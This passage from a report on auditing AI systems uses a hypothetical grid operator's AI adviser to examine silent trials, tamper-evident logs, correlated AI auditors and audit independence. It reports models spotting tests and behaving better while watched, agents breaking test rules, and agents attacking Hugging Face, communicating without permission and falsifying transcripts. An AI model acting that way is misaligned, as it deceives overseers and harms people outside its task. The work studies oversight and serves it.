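The trial may need to be long. At 20,000 recommendations a year, Norvale could collect 3,000 in about eight weeks. If all 3,000 were safe and independent, that would be enough to rule out an overload rate of 1 in 1,000. But eight calm weeks in spring would provide little evidence about storms, which worry Norvale's customers most. The adviser makes only 1,000 recommendations a year during storms, so the same test for storms alone would take three years.

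A silent trial also can't show where the adviser's plan would have led after the first disagreement. Once staff open a different switch from the one the adviser would have chosen, its next recommendation responds to their decision. The trial doesn't show whether staff would have accepted bad advice, either.

A system's accuracy is harder to measure once people act on its output. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the new sepsis model triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently, so the two could be compared directly on the same patients. But an alert might have led a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study used those orders to identify sepsis. The new model's alerts could therefore have made some of its predictions look correct. The overall rate of sepsis didn't change after the hospitals switched models, which suggests the effect was small.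 The researchers would have preferred to run both models silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts. Norvale can avoid this problem by running its silent trial before staff start to rely on the adviser.

### Watching staff use it

An auditor who sits in the control room for several shifts can see things that rarely appear in the logs, such as whether staff read the AI adviser's reasons, what they do when its advice contradicts a colleague, and how they hand over to the next shift. The auditor might notice tape over a warning light, or a pillar blocking the screen that shows sensor faults.

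People usually work more carefully when someone is watching, and an auditor who attends ten shifts may not see a single unsafe recommendation. Auditors can compare the logs from those shifts with the logs from others. If staff spend 40 seconds on each recommendation while the auditor is present and eight seconds otherwise, the comparison shows how much being watched changes their work. Unannounced drills also help, but Norvale has only 25 control-room staff, so sixty drills would include some people two or three times. Someone who has just failed a drill will be more alert in the next one.

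### Records that someone has changed or chosen

All these methods depend on records, and the auditee usually keeps them. After a night when something went wrong, someone at Norvale might change the recorded time of an engineer's decision to reject the adviser's recommendation. Tamper-evident logging makes such a change detectable, though it doesn't prevent it. The logging software computes a short code, called a hash, from each entry and includes it in the next one. If anyone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, and correcting the stored hash would change the hash of every later entry.

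Norvale could still rewrite the whole log from that point on. To prevent this, the software sends the latest hash to an outsider, such as the regulator, every few minutes. The outsider can't read the log from the hash but can use it later to check that Norvale hasn't changed the log. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, but Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that it doesn't require the logs to be tamper-evident.

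Hashing protects an entry only after the software has recorded it. If the software writes a false entry, the hashes will still match. As a further safeguard, the software can run on secure hardware that produces cryptographic proof of which program made each record. This adds cost, depends on the hardware maker, and can't help if the program is badly designed.

Authentic records can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that monitored 3,413 web addresses and found that it might have read only part of the content at 82 of them. At 74 of these, its tool had stopped at exactly its size limit. A hash of a partial document is still valid, so an auditor who checked only for tampering would have accepted it. They propose that each important record state whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what the auditee left out and why. At Norvale, that statement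 would show that a set of logs excluded storms.

### AI tools that miss the same things

Auditors increasingly use AI to review logs because there are too many for people to read. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic did this when investigating the break-ins by its own models. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of relevant transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic found these transcripts only while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The new search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

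Random sampling would have been impractical, because if each incident sat in a single transcript, an investigator would have to read more than half of the 481 million transcripts for a 95% chance of finding even one of the four. But Claude was reviewing the behaviour of other Claude models, and might overlook whatever they had overlooked. Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but weak check on the method, since Anthropic already knew that people or AI tools could find those cases.

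Suppose the adviser and the auditor's AI tool each miss 10% of dangerous situations. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1%. If the tool uses the same underlying model and makes exactly the same mistakes, both miss 10%, and the tool catches nothing that the adviser missed.

Using models from several companies helps less than one might expect. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 2026 study by Guneet Kohli in which nine AI judges from seven model families made such similar errors that they were worth about two independent votes. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, at which the adviser and the tool would both miss about 5% of dangerous situations. The judges were scoring AI-written text, so the figure for audits could be quite different. People also make similar errors. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programs that people wrote separately to the same specification failed together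 far more often than chance would predict.

For the most important checks, the auditor can use a short program that doesn't learn, such as one that compares each recommendation with the list of lines under repair. It has none of a language model's tendencies, and anyone can rerun it. But it checks only what its author thought of, so people still need to read a sample of logs. In another METR study from 2025, an AI agent often wrote code that passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

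The auditor can also measure how much an AI tool misses before relying on it. AISI used cases its staff had identified by hand to test a tool that spots cheating by AI models. It revised the tool several times to reduce false alarms, but still treats the tool's counts as minimums. Norvale's auditor could plant fifty known violations in a copy of the logs and see how many the tool finds, as long as the tool's developer doesn't know what they are.

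### Models that recognise a test

Some advanced AI models now recognise tests without having been programmed to, which makes their good behaviour in a test harder to interpret. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that posed a similar problem, with software that engineers had deliberately written to detect an official emissions test and reduce pollution while it lasted.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

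A model can consider whether it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic's own examination of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring an effect. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity, and linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic didn't report whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair because readers can't correct a test result for a bias of unknown size and direction.

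A small experiment suggests that the bias can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task it could complete by taking a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when it was told in the instructions that the task was part of a test of behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, this comparison used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

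A model that knows it is being tested can also use the test as an excuse for bad behaviour. In the AISI incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

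METR ran into a related problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in an evaluation that OpenAI had to approve before publication. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The model broke the rules of the test more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

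| How METR counted attempts that broke the rules | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. It relied instead on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR was right to publish all three, because a reader who saw only the first would have thought METR knew much more than it did.

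METR also saw the model reason about the test environment. The model's bad behaviour was easy to see, which somewhat reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. But if a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks outsiders can't determine whether this has happened by testing a model before release, and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

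Many infrastructure systems, such as a program that forecasts demand from temperature and time of day, cannot detect an audit. If Norvale's adviser is built on a frontier language model, though, it may be able to, so the auditor should rely more on silent trials and real logs, where the inputs are those of ordinary work. The auditor can also compare the adviser's behaviour in drills with its behaviour on similar real nights, and treat a large difference as a finding in itself.

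### Grading an audit's independence

Professional codes usually treat an auditor as either independent or not. In September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed grading audits of AI agents separately on who controls the auditor, how much the auditor's AI has in common with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence.

| Grade | Party | AI used for auditing | Integrity of evidence |
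|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Different version of the model, with shared tools or hosting | Ordinary logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside organisation that the auditee pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed logs that an outsider can check for later changes |
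| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI components, and a separate route to the data | Records from secure hardware that proves which software made them |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If an outside firm that Norvale pays uses another vendor's AI to examine ordinary logs, the audit scores 2, 2 and 1, for an overall grade of 1. Having the regulator appoint the auditor would leave the overall grade at 1, but tamper-evident logs would raise it to 2. If the vendor won't reveal which model the adviser uses, the second grade can't exceed 1. A named person must always sign the opinion, however much of the work AI has done.

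Ghanem and Al-Bander also built a mathematical model of how well different audits would detect faults. In the worst case, an outside firm that used the auditee's own model family caught 8.9% of the faults the auditee had missed. An in-house team with an unrelated AI and the most secure records caught 51.6%. This would suggest that Norvale should spend money on better technology before worrying about who employs the auditor.

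But the researchers assumed the values behind those percentages, and they warn against treating the results as real detection rates. The model leaves out anything that human auditors find on their own. It also assumes that an outside firm reports 90% of the faults it finds, even when the auditee is paying. In Gujarat, the plants paid their pollution auditors, who passed most of the plants that broke the limit for boiler dust. If AI auditors behaved similarly, changing who pays them would matter much more than the model suggests.

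Because the overall grade is the lowest of the three, a strong mandate can't make up for worthless evidence. A regulator's auditor who used the auditee's model to read the system's own account of itself would score 0. But a single grade leaves out a lot. In the researchers' model, the share of faults caught in the worst case by audits with an overall grade of 1 ranged from none to 51.6%, so they want auditors to publish all three grades. They also suggest minimum grades for different levels of risk, such as 3, 2 and 3 for safety-critical systems, but describe these as placeholders.

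The three grades don't measure whether the auditor asked the right questions, so an audit of Norvale that left out storms could still score 3 on each. No one has shown that higher grades lead to better audits, either. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose an experiment to test this, in which researchers would plant known faults in AI agents, have AI auditors with different degrees of similarity examine them, and count how many faults each auditor finds.

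## Setting the timetable, and how audits are delayed or cut short

Norvale's auditor needs about eight weeks for the silent trial. If the adviser goes live in three weeks, the auditor can't finish the trial, even with generous access. An auditee can therefore weaken an audit by answering requests slowly, even if it refuses none of them.

### When to audit

Faults are cheapest to fix before deployment, when nobody yet relies on the system. But the pressure to finish an audit is also greatest then, because the company has often promised customers a launch date. The auditor also can't yet see how staff will treat the system after a year of mostly good advice.

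Audits at fixed intervals can pick up slow changes of that kind, but a fault may go undiscovered between visits. If faults arise at random times, they last half the interval on average before an auditor arrives. That is six months for a yearly audit and about six weeks for a quarterly one. The regional bodies that audit American grid companies visit the main operators at least once every three years. This may be often enough to check the fence around a substation, but a vendor could update an AI system dozens of times between visits.

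A change or an incident can also trigger an audit. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", unless it planned the change and documented it in the first assessment. The provider initially judges whether a change is substantial, and has an obvious incentive to call it minor. Norvale's contract could prevent disputes over this by naming the events that trigger an audit, such as a new model version or an unsafe recommendation that staff accepted.

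In a continuous audit, software checks every recommendation against fixed rules and alerts the auditor when something looks wrong. It can catch a fault within hours, if the rules cover it. Norvale would do best with a full audit before launch, automatic checks from then on, regular drills, and a shorter audit after each new version.

The shorter audits are necessary because a finding applies to one version of a system in one setting. Suppose the vendor updates the adviser every month, and each update has a 5% chance of breaking one of Norvale's four claims. The chance that at least one update in a year does so is:

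*1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46*

A year-old report would then be only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The 5% figure is invented, but an auditor could estimate the real one by running the same tests on past versions of the system.

A finding can become outdated before the auditor publishes it. OpenAI has given outside testers early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved before training has finished. Starting on a checkpoint gives testers more time, but the company may keep changing the model while they work. The simplest remedy is to repeat a sample of the tests on the final version and withdraw any finding that no longer holds.

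### How the time disappears

Suppose Norvale sets aside twelve weeks for the audit before a launch on September 1. Its lawyers and the auditor's lawyers spend the first three arguing about liability. The vendor sends the logs two weeks late without the records from storms, and the auditor waits another two weeks for those. Norvale then asks twice to drop the faulty-sensor tests, and each request leads to a week of meetings. Only three weeks remain for the audit. Each delay has an ordinary explanation, and this could happen without anyone intending to cut the audit short.

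In three weeks the adviser makes about 1,150 recommendations. Even if all of them were safe, the auditor could rule out only overload rates above about 1 in 385, which is not enough to confirm Norvale's claim of 1 in 1,000. Because the launch date is fixed, a two-week delay shortens the auditor's testing by two weeks instead of postponing the launch. The drills and storm simulations lose the most time because they come last, while the document review comes first and is not shortened.

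A shortage of auditors can delay the start of an audit. When stricter EU rules on medical devices took effect in 2021, too few notified bodies were ready to apply them, and manufacturers commonly waited 13 to 18 months for a certificate. Frontier AI companies could face a similar wait, because those that signed the White House accord all have to hire an auditor by December 31 from a field of a few hundred specialists.

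### Shortened testing at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave safety testers from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but have since sometimes had less than a week. One current tester called this "reckless". A former member of OpenAI's technical staff objected to the use of checkpoints, saying it was bad practice to release a different model from the one the company had evaluated.

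Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are", according to Outsource Accelerator. OpenAI also told the Financial Times that automated tests had sped up its evaluations. This is plausible for benchmarks, which a computer can run overnight, but less convincing for work in which experts spend weeks trying to draw out a dangerous ability, because they have to think about each failure before trying again.

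The same month, METR said publicly that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 model "in a relatively short time" and with only simple supporting software, according to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected more effort to produce higher scores, so the hurried test probably understated the model's capabilities. According to a correction in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, METR did not mean, as some readers thought, that OpenAI had given it less time than for o1, the previous major reasoning model.

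METR's access varied across later evaluations. In October 2025, it published a review of OpenAI's experiment with a deliberately dangerous copy of gpt-oss (METR, 2025). It worked from a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts of tests on another model, and did not attempt a full assessment of gpt-oss or of the decision to release it. For its study of four companies in early 2026, METR had more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. It tentatively planned to repeat the study late that year.

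But that study covered agents the companies used internally, and METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic was also separate from any launch. Although both are good evidence that outsiders now see more, they only weakly support the claim that testers get more time before a release. METR had already argued in its o3 evaluation that testing a model's abilities before deployment is not enough to manage the risk.

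### What hurry does to auditors

Accountants have studied time pressure for decades. In a 1970s survey for an American commission on auditors' responsibilities, more than half of respondents admitted to having signed off a required step without completing it. In 2019, Julie Persellin and colleagues reported that the more than 700 auditors they surveyed worked, on average, five hours a week beyond the point at which they thought quality began to suffer. At the peak of the busy season, the auditors often worked 20 hours a week beyond that point.

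Those figures are auditors' own impressions, but a change in American law provided a more objective test. From 2003, many listed companies had to file their annual reports within 75 days of the end of the financial year instead of 90, and the largest later had to file within 60. Tamara Lambert and colleagues found in 2017 that the quality of reported earnings fell where the new deadlines left auditors less time.

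The clearest effect sizes come from food hygiene. Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel analysed about 12,000 inspections of restaurants and other food businesses. Without being asked to be lenient, inspectors recorded roughly 4% fewer violations for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day, and about 5% fewer when a visit might run past their usual finishing time.

The effect was only 5% among people who still carried out the inspection. Norvale's auditor faces that problem and a worse one, because a three-week audit leaves out some tests altogether. A tired inspector might miss one dirty fridge in twenty, but an auditor with no time for storm drills will miss every fault that only those drills would reveal.

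### The investigation at OpenAI

The most detailed public record of an AI audit's timetable is in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which also sets out the audit's terms in detail. The audit concerned the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its agents were responsible, and on July 29 it agreed terms for an outside investigation, which began that evening. The team consisted of two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, who worked for METR as a contractor. They took no fee.

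The agreement limited the team to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they worked together, and whether the nature of the test contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last one. The agreement left out three topics from METR's own recently published outline for such investigations: whether the incident was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Those topics would help most in predicting the next incident. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs.

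The review also covered a narrow period. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives it as July 7 to 13. The period formally started on June 26, but nearly all the data the team reviewed came from July 7 or later. OpenAI said it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to one of the company's internal systems that day, and July 13 because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. However, agents had been communicating without permission since May, and they kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems until July 19.

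These limits kept the outsiders away from some of OpenAI's most awkward decisions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team noticed warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what was happening. When OpenAI rebuilt the affected service that month, it also deleted the agents' earlier messages. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but the outsiders on METR's team had no mandate to check it, and some of the evidence was gone before they arrived.

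OpenAI had planned for two days on its premises. The team ended up with six, over three visits, and the evidence changed a great deal between them:

| Visit | Records of individual agents' work (transcripts) | How complete they were |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 at first, then roughly 200 more | Unknown, so the team could not draw confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so | A minority of the relevant activity, and only about 30% by OpenAI's own later check |
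| August 15–16 | Almost 1,200, partly overlapping with the earlier set | Over 90% of the activity on the agents' main message board |

The team found the gap by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three of these to an agent. On the last visit, they repeated the test with the larger set and a new sample, and traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent.

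On August 3, the team asked OpenAI for broader data but offered to go ahead with what they had if the report described the gaps. OpenAI accepted the offer because assembling the rest would take substantial extra time. It then invited the team back anyway and, after they pointed out how much was missing, collected the larger set. Most of the analysis in the published report comes from that final visit. The team also learned only then that agents had managed to falsify small parts of some transcripts, which a report written to the original two-day plan would have missed.

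Even with more time, the team could not question the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI told the team that its own researchers could not use the model either. This is a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it meant the team could not vary the circumstances and see whether the model would behave differently.

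Three people also could not read more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents. They used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack on a small scale. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and a third described a malicious act so mildly that its account was misleading. The team expects other errors remain and cannot rule out that the model deliberately misled them. They think the work would have been impossible in the time without AI, so Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, goes too far in treating the investigation as a failed test of the idea that people can use AI to keep other AI in check. But the investigation does show how a short schedule makes auditors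 more dependent on tools they can't check.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI cut nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. More troublingly, the investigators acknowledge in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims. Few auditors would admit this, and the admission makes the rest of the report easier to trust, but readers still can't tell which decisions the concern affected, or by how much.

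OpenAI describes the investigation as independent, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the outside work informed the company's own analysis. The investigators spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers, found them forthcoming, and called the exercise "an excellent precedent". Platformer points out that OpenAI was not required to publish so much detail.

Critics online thought the team was far too small and its questions far too narrow. Some argued that the investigation wasn't independent because OpenAI could edit the result and decline to invite anyone next time. Goyal and colleagues cite the investigation's limits as a sign that auditors' authority remains unresolved even after serious incidents.

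Both sides have a point because they are judging different things. Once the work had started, OpenAI was generous with data, computing power and extra days. But it had set the questions and dates beforehand, and those hardly changed. American air-crash investigators, by comparison, have legal powers to obtain evidence, decide what to examine, and usually take one to two years.

### Justified delay and obstruction

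Some delays make an audit safer or fairer. Norvale would be right to stop its auditor from switching off the adviser during a heatwave, when a mistake could black out a hospital. Grid companies normally schedule risky work for spring or autumn, when demand is low, and the auditor should wait until then. A hospital may need a few weeks to remove names from patient records. A company dealing with a live break-in has to contain it before the auditor can interview its engineers.

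An obstructive company can give exactly the same reasons, so the auditor has to look at how it behaves:

| What to look at | Signs of a justified delay | Signs of obstruction |
|---|---|---|
| The reason | It is specific, in writing, and an outsider can check it | It is vague, or changes once the auditor has dealt with it |
| When the company raises it | As soon as it knows about the problem | Just before a deadline, or after a bad early result |
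| The new date | The company proposes one and keeps to it | There is none, or it keeps moving |
| Other work | Interviews and document reviews continue | The whole audit stops |
| The evidence | The company preserves it in the meantime | Records change or disappear |
| The launch | The company postpones it as well | The company keeps the original date |

The last row is probably the most useful. If Norvale needs a month to find a safe test window and postpones the launch by a month, it gains nothing from the delay. If it still plans to launch on September 1, the auditor should ask why the grid is too fragile for a supervised test but not for live use of the adviser.

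No single sign proves much, because an overworked engineer can miss deadlines just as a hostile manager can. The auditor should keep a dated log of every request and answer to reveal any pattern. By these signs, OpenAI's late delivery of data looks justified. The company gave a reason, the investigators had agreed to go ahead without the data, and the larger set arrived within two weeks. The loss of the agents' early messages also seems to have been an accident during the repair work, but it suggests that a company should copy its records before making repairs.

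### Keeping to the timetable

Norvale's contract can remove much of the advantage of delay. It should start by setting a deadline for each set of data. If a spot check against the switches' own records shows that many log entries are missing, Norvale has not yet delivered the data, even if it claims in its covering letter that it has.

Extensions should then be automatic. Each day that Norvale or its vendor is late delays the report by a day, and the auditor always gets eight weeks for the silent trial after the last essential data arrives. Without this clause, the auditor has to ask for more time and risks seeming slow or difficult. METR's team got its extra days because OpenAI chose to offer them, and another company might not have.

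Missed dates should also be public, or at least known to the regulator. An American listed company that can't file its annual report on time has to notify the securities regulator within one business day of the deadline and explain why. It then gets 15 more days. A similar notice from Norvale would take little effort to write, and a regulator who received three in a row would know to ask questions. The auditor should have to report its own missed dates the same way.

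The strongest remedy is to forbid the launch until the auditor has reported. Norvale would then want the audit finished too. But a slow auditor could hold up a useful system, so the contract needs a deadline after which Norvale can ask the regulator to appoint another auditor. It also needs an exception for emergencies. If the vendor discovers a security hole, Norvale should install the fix at once, tell the regulator the same day, and have the new version tested within two weeks.

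After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of safety, at what it describes as significant cost. This is a counterexample to the objection, which developers may raise, that they can't stop work to wait for an auditor. OpenAI also adopted a rule that staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts about its models is false. An audit contract could likewise require a launch to stop while an auditor's question remains unanswered.

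For a developer, though, a ban on public release would come too late. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and it did the damage during a test. An outside check would have to be finished before the company first runs such a model with reduced safeguards.

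## Drafting the findings under pressure from the audited organisation

Norvale's auditor gives control-room staff 60 unsafe recommendations in drills, and they accept four. Their 93% rejection rate is below the 95% Norvale claimed, so the auditor drafts a finding that the company fails this criterion. Norvale responds to the draft with switch records showing that the line was already dead in two of the four failed drills, so the advice was harmless. The auditor drops those two drills, which raises the rejection rate to 56 out of 58, or 97%, and Norvale passes.

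Both corrections are accurate, but Norvale's engineers looked only at the drills their colleagues had failed. They had no reason to mention that in two drills counted as passes, staff began to act on the bad advice before rejecting it. If the auditor counted those as failures, the rate would fall back to 93%. An auditor who accepts corrections from the audited organisation therefore needs to re-check a sample of the favourable results just as carefully.

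### From draft to final report

Auditors show the auditee a draft because the people who run a system can often spot the auditors' mistakes. METR did this when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR started on March 6, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14, and delivered two versions of its review on April 27, one assessing the risk report as it stood and the other allowing for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make.

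One correction concerned a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could soon do the job of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic had reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold, but one had never directly answered the question. METR called this a significant issue in the first version, then dropped it from the second because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. In both versions, METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show this.

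METR (2026) published both versions in May and recommended the first to readers. METR (2026) had also published two versions of a review in March, with an appendix on the differences. In the summary of the second May version, METR states that it had no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence, and it mentions the miscounted answer only in a footnote and an appendix. If METR had released that version alone, many readers would probably have missed the error. Anthropic had good reason to correct its report, and METR was right to keep the original criticism prominent.

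Requests about tone are harder to judge than corrections of fact. Norvale could fairly object to the word "reckless" if the auditor has no evidence about what its managers knew. It might also ask to replace "staff accepted unsafe advice" with "staff did not always make full use of the available information". The hospital that depends on Norvale might order a backup generator after reading the original wording, but probably not after reading the replacement. The auditor should refuse a change of wording that would lead a reader to act differently when the evidence is the same.

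Redactions need a similar test. Norvale can reasonably ask the auditor to remove the name of the substation where the adviser performed worst, because an attacker could use it, but that doesn't justify removing the fact that the adviser performed badly somewhere. The auditor can also ask whether Norvale would have wanted the same cut if the result had been good. Readers can sometimes check this themselves. If a report names the best substations and withholds the worst, security is probably not the only motive.

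A confidentiality agreement can hide the fact that a report was redacted. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR did all its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under such agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. Readers of a report written on those terms can't tell whether the auditor found no problems or had to leave them out. They need at least a statement of who reviewed the draft, what the reviewers had the power to change, and whether they used that power.

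### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published its assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR staff had worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR alone controlled the methods and conclusions.

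Most of the team concluded that, on clearly specified tasks, Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted the restriction to clearly specified tasks.

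Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more a developer gets from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

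Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the same grounds and said the redacted material was also commercially sensitive. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and complained that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

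Anthropic's reason is credible, because a technique that speeds up research at one company would probably work at another. But readers lose a great deal. The main public evidence is a composite of many benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Under METR's other assumptions, the figure ranges from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Readers have to take METR's word that the hidden evidence supports a figure near two.

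METR's access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic's public risk report of August described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and judged it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

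The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it would have passed a simple fact-check, but it left readers more certain than the company was. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

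Anthropic also narrowed the work partway through by dropping a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion on this, so there was no bad finding to suppress, but the public lost an answer that would have helped it judge the company's priorities. METR disclosed the change, as well as the fact that one of its team members had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. It said a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

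### Who can approve or block publication

METR's publication terms have varied between projects, even at the same company. During the review of the February risk report, Anthropic could veto publication. It didn't use the veto, made no redactions, and let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way. METR wanted future agreements to allow redactions only. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic had given up its veto by October.

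The change was uneven. In September, between those two arrangements, Anthropic could edit METR's summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.1. METR wrote the first draft and approved the final text, which Anthropic published in its own document about the model.

OpenAI had more control over METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to a note at the top of METR's post, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve it. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the review would check for confidential information and not judge the conclusions. METR states that it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result of the review. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

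The informal understanding seems to have held, but it might not hold for a more embarrassing report. The communications team's role is also hard to justify, because the team is usually there to protect the company's reputation, whereas lawyers and security staff can judge whether a detail is secret.

An evaluator can describe its redactions in some detail without revealing the content they protect. A reader on the forum LessWrong asked about the redactions in METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. Sato, a METR staff member, replied that METR had removed details of its checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato added that none of these redactions had affected the conclusions.

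The table compares the terms of METR's work with those of the assessors that OpenAI took on in November.

| Work | Company's power before publication | What the evaluator could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's early pilots on GPT-4 and Claude | Full confidentiality | No right to disclose findings outside the companies |
| METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | Redaction and a general veto | That the review was under way, and whether Anthropic had redacted anything |
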